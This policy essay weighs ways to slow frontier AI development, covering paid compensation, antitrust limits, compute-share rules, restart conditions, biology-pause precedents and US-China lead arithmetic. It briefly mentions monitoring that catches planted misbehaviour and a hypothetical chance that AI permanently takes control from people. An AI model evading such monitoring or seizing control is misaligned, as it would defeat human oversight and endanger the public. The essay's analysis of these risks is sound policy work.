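HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make a common refrigerant. Under a United Nations program, factories in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. They sold the credits to companies in rich countries. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost a few thousand euros and, at €10 per credit, earned €117,000.

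Michael Wara, who studies carbon markets, estimated in 2007 that some factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. To prevent abuse, the rules limited which factories qualified and how much waste gas they could claim for. But Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some factories produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for it and less when they couldn't. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

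If a government paid developers in proportion to the danger they avoided, or to the size of the model they postponed, developers would have a reason to announce frightening plans. A company could schedule an enormous training run it never intended to start, then accept money to cancel it.

When fishery managers bought 79 fishing boats off New England, the fish those boats would have caught became available to other people, and owners who held unused permits started fishing again. In 2005 the economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila showed that buybacks can also do harm before they happen, because owners who expect one have a reason to invest in more boats that they can sell to the government if fishing goes badly.

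The same could happen with AI startups. Suppose a new developer needs $2 billion and has a 30% chance of being worth $5 billion. Its expected value is $1.5 billion, so investors should refuse. But if they expect the government to pay $1 billion for it when it fails, the expected value rises to $2.2 billion and they should invest, so the prospect of a buyout creates a new competitor.

To stop people from inflating their claims, a government could base each developer's payment on its revenue or computing power before the scheme became public, and exclude companies founded later. But a new company could still take the paid developers' customers. Fishery managers have to limit new permits as well as buy old boats, but AI has no permit system that a government could use in the same way.

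### Paying too much, or not at all

Germany struggled to work out what the coal companies would have done without the money. Critics said the €4.35 billion was too generous because rising carbon prices would have made many of the plants unprofitable well before 2038. The critics gained some support two years later, when RWE, the larger company, agreed to close its lignite plants by 2030 for no additional compensation. For hard coal plants, Germany held auctions in which owners bid the smallest payment they would accept to close. In the first auction, the average winning bid was about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the limit of €165,000.

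Any payment to an AI developer would raise the same doubt. Anthropic delayed pre-training in November without being paid to, and OpenAI paused twice after accidents. A compensation fund might have paid both companies for delays they would have chosen anyway. An auction would help show the least a developer would accept, but it needs many bidders. Four or five companies that know each other well could all ask for too much.

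Ecuador had the opposite problem when President Rafael Correa asked other countries for half of what the oil under the Yasuní park was expected to earn, in return for leaving it in the ground. Every country would benefit from the avoided emissions whether it contributed or not, so most left the payment to others. Germany's development minister also worried that other oil producers would ask for the same treatment, and donors couldn't be sure that a later president would keep the promise. Correa had openly said he would drill if the money didn't come, and in 2013 he did.

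In 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, with no payment from abroad. Public opinion may be able to stop a project when a fund can't, though by then the wells had been producing for seven years. The failure of Correa's offer is a bad sign for any international fund that relies on donations to slow AI. A fund with compulsory contributions, or one that a single government pays for, would have a better chance.

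### Why rivals may not simply pay each other

If governments won't pay, AI developers might consider paying each other. Ireland's beef processors tried this in 2002. The industry had too many slaughterhouses, so the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, planned to remove a quarter of the industry's capacity. Processors that stayed would pay a levy on the cattle they slaughtered to compensate those that left, which would scrap their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years.

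The plan followed a study, commissioned by the industry and a government agency, that recommended cutting capacity. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless ruled in 2008, in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society*, that the plan's object was to restrict competition. The judges said an agreement can have such an object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The processors could still argue that the benefits justified an exception, but they later abandoned the case.

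The levy was €2 per animal up to a company's usual share and €11 beyond that, so it also discouraged the remaining companies from expanding. A fund that charged developers more as they trained larger models, and paid the proceeds to those that stopped, would look very similar. Safety is a better reason for such an agreement than excess slaughterhouse capacity, but under the Irish judgment, a good reason would not by itself stop the agreement from counting as a restriction of competition in Europe.

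American courts were more flexible in a case about medicines. Solvay, which sold a testosterone gel, had sued companies that wanted to sell cheaper copies. In the settlement, those companies agreed not to sell them until 2015, more than five years before Solvay's patent expired, and Solvay paid them millions of dollars. One of them, Actavis, received an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year. The companies said the money was for marketing and other services.

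An invented example shows why both sides might like such a deal. Suppose Solvay would earn 100 a year alone, but if a copier entered the market, Solvay would earn 40 and the copier 20. If Solvay pays the copier 30 to stay away, Solvay keeps 70 and the copier gets 30. Both are better off than if they competed, but patients pay higher prices.

In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that such payments are neither automatically illegal nor protected by the patent. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a large payment with no good explanation suggests the company is buying freedom from competition. AI developers are in an even weaker position than Solvay, whose patent might have legally kept the copiers out.

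Legal problems aside, a payment between rivals may do nothing for safety. If Anthropic paid OpenAI to stop and carried on at full speed, one fewer developer would be racing, but the fastest could still move as quickly as before, with more customers to pay for its research. If all developers slowed down together, a payment would be needed only if some lost much more than others.

A merger has a similar weakness. Two developers with 100,000 chips each can train separate models, but if they merge, they can train one model on 200,000. The merged company faces less pressure from competitors, so it may be more careful, but nothing requires it to be. American law also forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and with so few frontier developers, regulators would probably try to block a merger between any two of the leaders.

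### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do something like a merger without being paid for it. It was worried about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but would typically start helping once the other project seemed more likely than not to succeed within two years.

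The clause would help OpenAI save face, because its leaders could say they were keeping a promise from the company's early days. But OpenAI would give up its position in the race, and its only return would be a safer world. That made more sense for the small nonprofit that wrote the charter than for a company with $50 billion in annualized revenue that plans to sell shares in 2027.

The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. Anthropic could plausibly claim to qualify, given what it says about its own progress, but OpenAI is still competing with it. Even if OpenAI honored the clause, an agreement to stop competing with Anthropic could get both companies into antitrust trouble.

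The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but according to Euronews (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in April do not mention stepping aside. Altman has also written that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" is for "no one to have the ring" and to share the technology broadly, which is hard to reconcile with helping a single project finish first. OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

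### Sharing the winnings

Developers could instead make winning less valuable. Under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output, or over $1 trillion a year. No company earns close to that much, so the promise costs almost nothing when a company signs it. It is therefore easy to make and does not frighten investors much.

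A windfall clause would weaken the incentive to race but not remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual slowdown. If each developer gave away half of everything above 2, those payoffs would fall to 3 and 2.5, and the gain from racing would shrink from 1 to 0.5. A windfall clause is mainly a way of spreading the benefits of AI, which is what it was designed to do.

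Sharing profits with the developer that slowed down would work better. Suppose each developer gives the other 30% of whatever it gets. Racing alone is then worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual slowdown. A developer that slows while its rival races gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get if both raced. Slowing down is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. But the calculation treats the payoffs as money, and a company can't hand over 30% of its influence or reputation.

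Google already shares in a rival's success to some extent, because it invests in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers of computing. A company that owned 10% of a competitor would recover about a tenth of any value it lost to that competitor while slowing down. A stake that size is too small to change the company's decision, and a much larger one would worry competition regulators.

Open profit-sharing between competitors has failed in court before. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that two Tucson newspapers had violated antitrust law by fixing prices and pooling their profits. Congress responded the next year with a law allowing such arrangements when one of the newspapers was failing. AI developers would need a similar exemption from Congress to share profits openly.

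### Letting a slowed developer keep selling

Preventing the loss of revenue may be better than compensating developers for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require frontier developers to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to run models for outside customers. Another 25% or so would go to safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable.

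Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and now uses 50 for customers and 50 for research on capabilities. The rule would cut that research by 90%, to 5 units, while the computing available to customers would rise by 40%, to 70 units. The developer would fall behind its own plans, but it could sell more than before. The chief executive could tell investors about the added capacity as well as the delay to the next model.

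Revenue is less certain to rise. If every developer offered customers 40% more computing at the same time, prices would fall, and a 30% fall would leave revenue slightly lower. Anthropic might still benefit, because it could serve customers with its former research computers and stop renting some of the expensive short-term ones. OpenAI, whose customers have stopped increasing their spending, might have trouble selling the extra capacity.

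Developers could try to get around the rule by counting research as serving customers. A developer might have another company generate training data with the developer's models and then buy that data, or it might train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both and have outside auditors with extensive access check how the computers were used.

The project would make companies publish their results and, with some exceptions, their code, to stop them from disguising capabilities research as safety work. A company that did capabilities research on those computers would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The government could begin with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. But companies may refuse to test their best methods if they have to publish too much about them.

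A percentage limit allows more capabilities research as a company grows. A developer that doubled its computing from 100 units to 200 could double its capabilities research from 5 units to 10 and still comply. This could happen soon, since Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The government could lower the percentage as companies grew, or set an absolute limit.

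If the customer share rose to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause on capabilities, and any computers without customers would have to sit idle. Some progress could still continue, because staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

The project also considers a rule that would let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Developers could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait before using it to build the next one. This reverses the usual order, in which a company uses a model internally before customers get it. A developer worried about revenue would find this much easier to accept than a delayed release.

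None of these rules requires payments from taxpayers or between rivals, but they do require a law or an agreement that antitrust authorities will tolerate. They also protect a developer's revenue better than its lead. Under the 70% rule, an American company could keep every customer while a foreign competitor catches up.

### Should the people creating the risk get the money?

Many people would find it outrageous to pay AI companies to be careful. The companies chose to build a technology that their own leaders call dangerous, and their investors expected to keep the profits. Environmental policy is usually based on the principle that polluters should pay for the harm they cause. Compensation would instead have the public pay the AI companies, and those that had raced hardest would get the most.

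The most uncomfortable precedent is Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to compensate slave owners. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. Paying the owners helped get the law through Parliament, but it was deeply unjust.

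The usual reply is that a payment should be judged by what it prevents, not by whether the recipient deserves it. If a joint slowdown reduced the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, it would be worth $50 billion, and a government would serve its citizens well by paying $30 billion for it. This reasoning holds even if the companies behaved badly, though nobody has reliable figures of this kind.

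This argument works only if the government couldn't get the same slowdown for less. Germany paid its coal companies partly because they owned plants with valid permits and might have sued. AI developers have a weaker claim. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts rarely apply this to general safety rules, and nobody has promised the companies they can train whatever they like. A government willing to order a short wait probably wouldn't owe them anything for it.

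Payment is easier to defend for things that benefit people outside the company, such as published safety research, and for small developers that a delay would bankrupt. The money could also come from a legal levy on developers that kept racing, which the government would pay out to those that slowed. This would change developers' incentives in the same way as the 30% profit share. Taxpayers would owe nothing, and if every developer slowed down, no money would change hands. Because a law would impose the levy, the companies would avoid the trouble that the Irish beef processors got into by agreeing on one themselves.

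## How does a slowdown end, and what if some developers stay outside it?

A developer that gets money or legal protection for slowing down still has to worry about how it will speed up again. If its rivals restart first, or a regulator never lets it restart, it could permanently lose its competitive position after a three-month slowdown. In 1961 the Soviet Union came out of the nuclear test moratorium ahead because it had prepared in secret. Executives will therefore want to know how a slowdown ends before they agree to one.

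Published restart terms also help a developer save face. If safety-minded staff accuse the company of abandoning its principles when it speeds up, it can reply that it is following those terms. Anthropic has only part of this protection for its current delay, because the restart depends on whether Amodei is satisfied with progress.

### What to settle before slowing down

A fixed end date reassures investors, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. A slowdown with no end date could go on indefinitely. The developers could compromise on a date that they can vote to extend, but the outcome would then depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five developers vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to continue. The slowdown has only a 33% chance of continuing if that requires a unanimous vote, but is almost certain to continue if a unanimous vote is needed to end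 it.

The test for restarting should be one that developers can pass. Nobody can prove that a future model will be safe, so a company that had to prove it would never restart. But a company could show that hired experts spent a month trying to steal its model weights and failed, or that its monitoring caught 95% of the misbehavior testers planted. An outside evaluator should judge the results, since every developer would like to pass early and see its rivals fail.

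The order in which developers restart affects who is ahead afterwards. If they all restart on the same day, the leader keeps its lead, and the others may object. If each restarts when it passes the test, developers that do good safety work get a head start, but some may rush the work to get it. One compromise is for the first developer that passes to resume at half speed for a month while the others catch up on safety.

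The developers also need to agree on what happens if somebody cheats. If any suspected breach frees everyone to race, a false alarm could end the slowdown. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%. It would be safer to give evaluators two weeks to investigate first. If they confirmed the breach, the other developers could advance only as far as the cheater had.

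### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times, and three of those pauses show how the restart can go.

| Pause | Scope | Planned length | Actual length | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, worldwide and voluntary | Until scientists understood the hazards better, with a conference in early 1975 | 7 months to the conference, 23 months to US guidelines | Precautions matched to the risk of each experiment |
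| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Experiments that could help bird flu spread between mammals, voluntary | 60 days | 12 months | Restart country by country, once each government had set conditions |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Until the government adopted a new policy | 38 months | Official review of each project before funding |

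In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments that joined genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists largely complied. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines for the research in June 1976.

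The flu researchers promised to pause for 60 days but paused for a year, mainly because governments needed longer to decide how the work could continue safely. When the researchers ended their pause, they said that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet set its conditions for the work. The United States had not yet set its own, so some European laboratories could begin before American ones.

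The American funding pause of 2014 followed accidents with dangerous germs at government laboratories. It stopped 21 projects, but officials later made exceptions for 10 of them. Some exceptions were sensible, since the research might help with vaccines. An AI slowdown would also need exceptions for safety research, but it would not achieve much if half of the forbidden work qualified.

All three pauses ended once someone had written rules for doing the work more safely, so they lasted as long as the writing took. AI developers could shorten a slowdown by agreeing, before it starts, on the test for resuming work. If the rules don't exist yet, they should doubt any promise that the slowdown will last only a few weeks.

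The biologists had much less to lose than AI developers do. In 1974 no company depended on gene splicing for its revenue. Herbert Boyer, who signed Berg's letter that year, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, when the guidelines were almost ready. If the company had existed when he signed, its shareholders might have objected. Most of the researchers also relied on public money, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules.

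### Progress that builds up during a pause

An AI developer's computers would become much more powerful during a pause, unlike the biologists' laboratories. Suppose a rule stops training for a year but allows other research. During that year, the developer doubles its number of chips, and its researchers find methods that get three times as much out of each chip. Its first training run after the pause would effectively use six times as much computing as its last run before it. Without the pause, the developer would probably have built several models along the way, and evaluators could have studied each one instead of facing the whole increase at once.

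The AI Futures Project calls computing power that builds up in this way "dry tinder", because it could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Developers could also generate training data and save it for later. The group considers the problem more serious for an international agreement, which might last for years, than for a short slowdown in one country.

A limit on the size of training runs does not solve this problem, because better methods would make a model trained just under the limit more capable every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) recognize that such a limit is not enough in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They propose to ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic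 operations and to monitor those above 10²².

Several further limits would reduce the buildup:

- Governments could restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. It is much harder to stop people from having ideas than to stop them from using 10,000 chips.
- Developers could put their chips to other work. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could make sure selected data centers had been converted so that they can run models but not pre-train them.
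- Countries could require AI companies to publish their research, as the AI Futures Project recommends for an international deal. A company can't save up a discovery that its rivals have already read about.
- Developers could restart in steps. If each run could be at most twice as large as the last, the developer in the example would need three runs to use all its new capacity, and evaluators could test the model after each.

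A steady slowdown also leaves less unused knowledge to build up than a complete stop does, because developers keep using some of what they learn. This is a reason to prefer two years at half speed to a one-year stop, even though both give up a year of progress.

### How long does a lead last?

A developer or country that slows down while others carry on will eventually lose its lead. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that America led China in AI capabilities by about four to eight months. Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

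Suppose the leader is *m* months ahead, so the follower would need *m* months at its current pace to reach the leader's present level. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower doesn't slow down, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the lead lasts 2*m* months. More generally, a leader that moves at a fraction *s* of its old speed keeps its lead for *m*/(1 − *s*) months. The second column of the table applies this formula to a six-month lead.

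| Leader's speed | Lead lasts if the follower works independently | Lead lasts if half the follower's progress comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

A leader that refuses to fall behind an independent follower can delay dangerous AI by only as long as its lead. With a six-month lead, it could stop for 6 months or run at half speed for 12, and either way it would give up 6 months of progress. Slowing down more sharply uses up the lead sooner but doesn't change the total progress the leader can give up. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is more than a six-month lead can provide.

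### Copying and theft

A slowdown can last longer if followers copy the leader, because they have less to learn from when the leader slows. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use methods that Americans discovered. For this reason, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, rather than four to eight months. If the American lead is six months, this implies that about half of China's progress depends on current American progress, as the table's last column assumes. The leader could then give up 12 months of progress instead of 6.

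The calculation assumes that copying slows as soon as the leader does. But a follower could spend months learning from what the leader had already released, so the last column may be too optimistic.

Theft has the opposite effect. If a spy copies the weights of the leader's newest model, the follower gets the same model in a day. A leader whose advantage falls from six months to one could go at half speed for only two months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal most of it.

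But a developer that races can also lose its lead to theft. Choussat and Khoja think a country developing AI at full speed would soon see its secrets leak to its rival. A company that slows down and uses the time to improve its security might end up further ahead when it builds much more capable models. A developer should spend the first months of a slowdown on security, to protect what remains of its lead.

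Parrack also argues that the United States could recover if China caught up, because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power. If so, a developer would have to cut its research computing by about three quarters to halve its research speed. Parrack acknowledges that the American advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

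### Smaller developers and open models

The same arithmetic applies within the United States. If the five largest developers slowed to half speed, a smaller one that was nine months behind and kept its full pace could catch up in a year and a half. A rule could prevent this by limiting capability or computing power instead of naming companies. A startup could then grow freely until it approached the frontier, where it would face the same limits as everyone else.

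The large developers might try to get around such a rule by moving staff and chips to a new company. Scher and colleagues would address this by monitoring chips and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to many university laboratories that don't threaten any developer's lead. A higher limit would be easier to accept for a slowdown of a few months.

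Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can copy and modify the published weights, and nobody can recall them after a breach. China's DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft treaty would allow. People could keep using it even after the treaty made it illegal to train another like it.

Open models limit how long a developer can wait. If a free model becomes nearly as good as Claude, some customers will switch to it, even if every closed developer has agreed to slow down. But open models that learn from closed ones should also improve more slowly when the closed ones do. The essay *America First* makes the related point that the case for global coordination rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

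### Slow within the lead, or stop and negotiate?

Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allows. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could pull ahead if American companies slowed by more, and that China could then dominate democracies militarily. Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Slowing the follower gives the leader more time in the lead calculation. If controls cut China's pace by a quarter while American companies went at half speed, an independent follower would need 24 months instead of 12 to close a six-month gap.

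But the controls also make it harder for China to join a slowdown without losing face. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, described it as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions to hold it back. A researcher noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These critics have their own interests, but Xiang describes a real tension in the plan.

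A pause that preserves the leader's advantage appeals mainly to the leader, which was also the problem with Churchill's naval holiday. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be ready both to threaten to throttle China's AI progress and to give up the throttling in exchange for a joint slowdown. In Quek and Johnston's survey, however, American military threats did not make Chinese respondents more willing to accept restraint, so a public threat could make an agreement harder for Beijing to explain.

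The AI Futures Project wants a pause to come before negotiations. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard for an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Scher and colleagues go further, proposing a halt that could last for decades under a council led by the United States and China. They say the two countries would also need to bring in the rest of the world, because the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years.

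Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If one extra year is enough, the United States might be able to slow down alone. If the research needs the many years that Lifland expects, no country's lead is long enough. In a hypothetical example from Lifland's group, racing might carry a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. Careful regulation in the United States alone might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China, which would be a large improvement but still a terrible risk.

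They also disagree about what China would do. If half of China's progress comes from copying, a six-month halt would cut a six-month American lead to three months, so the United States could try Lifland's plan for a while and still restart ahead. A year-long halt would erase the lead. Amodei's plan avoids that risk, but Chinese leaders might see a growing American lead as a reason to act soon. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

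American developers can't choose between these plans alone, but they could prepare for either by making their terms for restarting depend on what China does. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could set a limit on risk, tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up. An executive could then tell investors how the company would respond if a Chinese competitor came close to catching up.

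A government might also refuse to let foreign inspectors in, or expel them later. Choussat and Khoja say the other side could then slow its development by cutting off chip supplies or by sabotaging suppliers and training runs. Such threats might discourage cheating, but sabotage could start a wider conflict, so restricting chip exports would be the safer first response.

### The incident hotline

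President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown on 14 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Eleven days later, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November. Before the visit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

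The two governments announced their dialogue without agreeing on what to call its subject. The American statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As with the two translations of the Hainan letter, each government could use its own words at home.

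The hotline does not commit either country to slow down, and Amodei, who welcomed it, still wants to keep the export controls. But if American officials saw signs of a forbidden training run in China during a later slowdown, they could use the hotline to ask about it before letting their own companies restart. They would still need inspectors or other evidence to know whether the answer was true.
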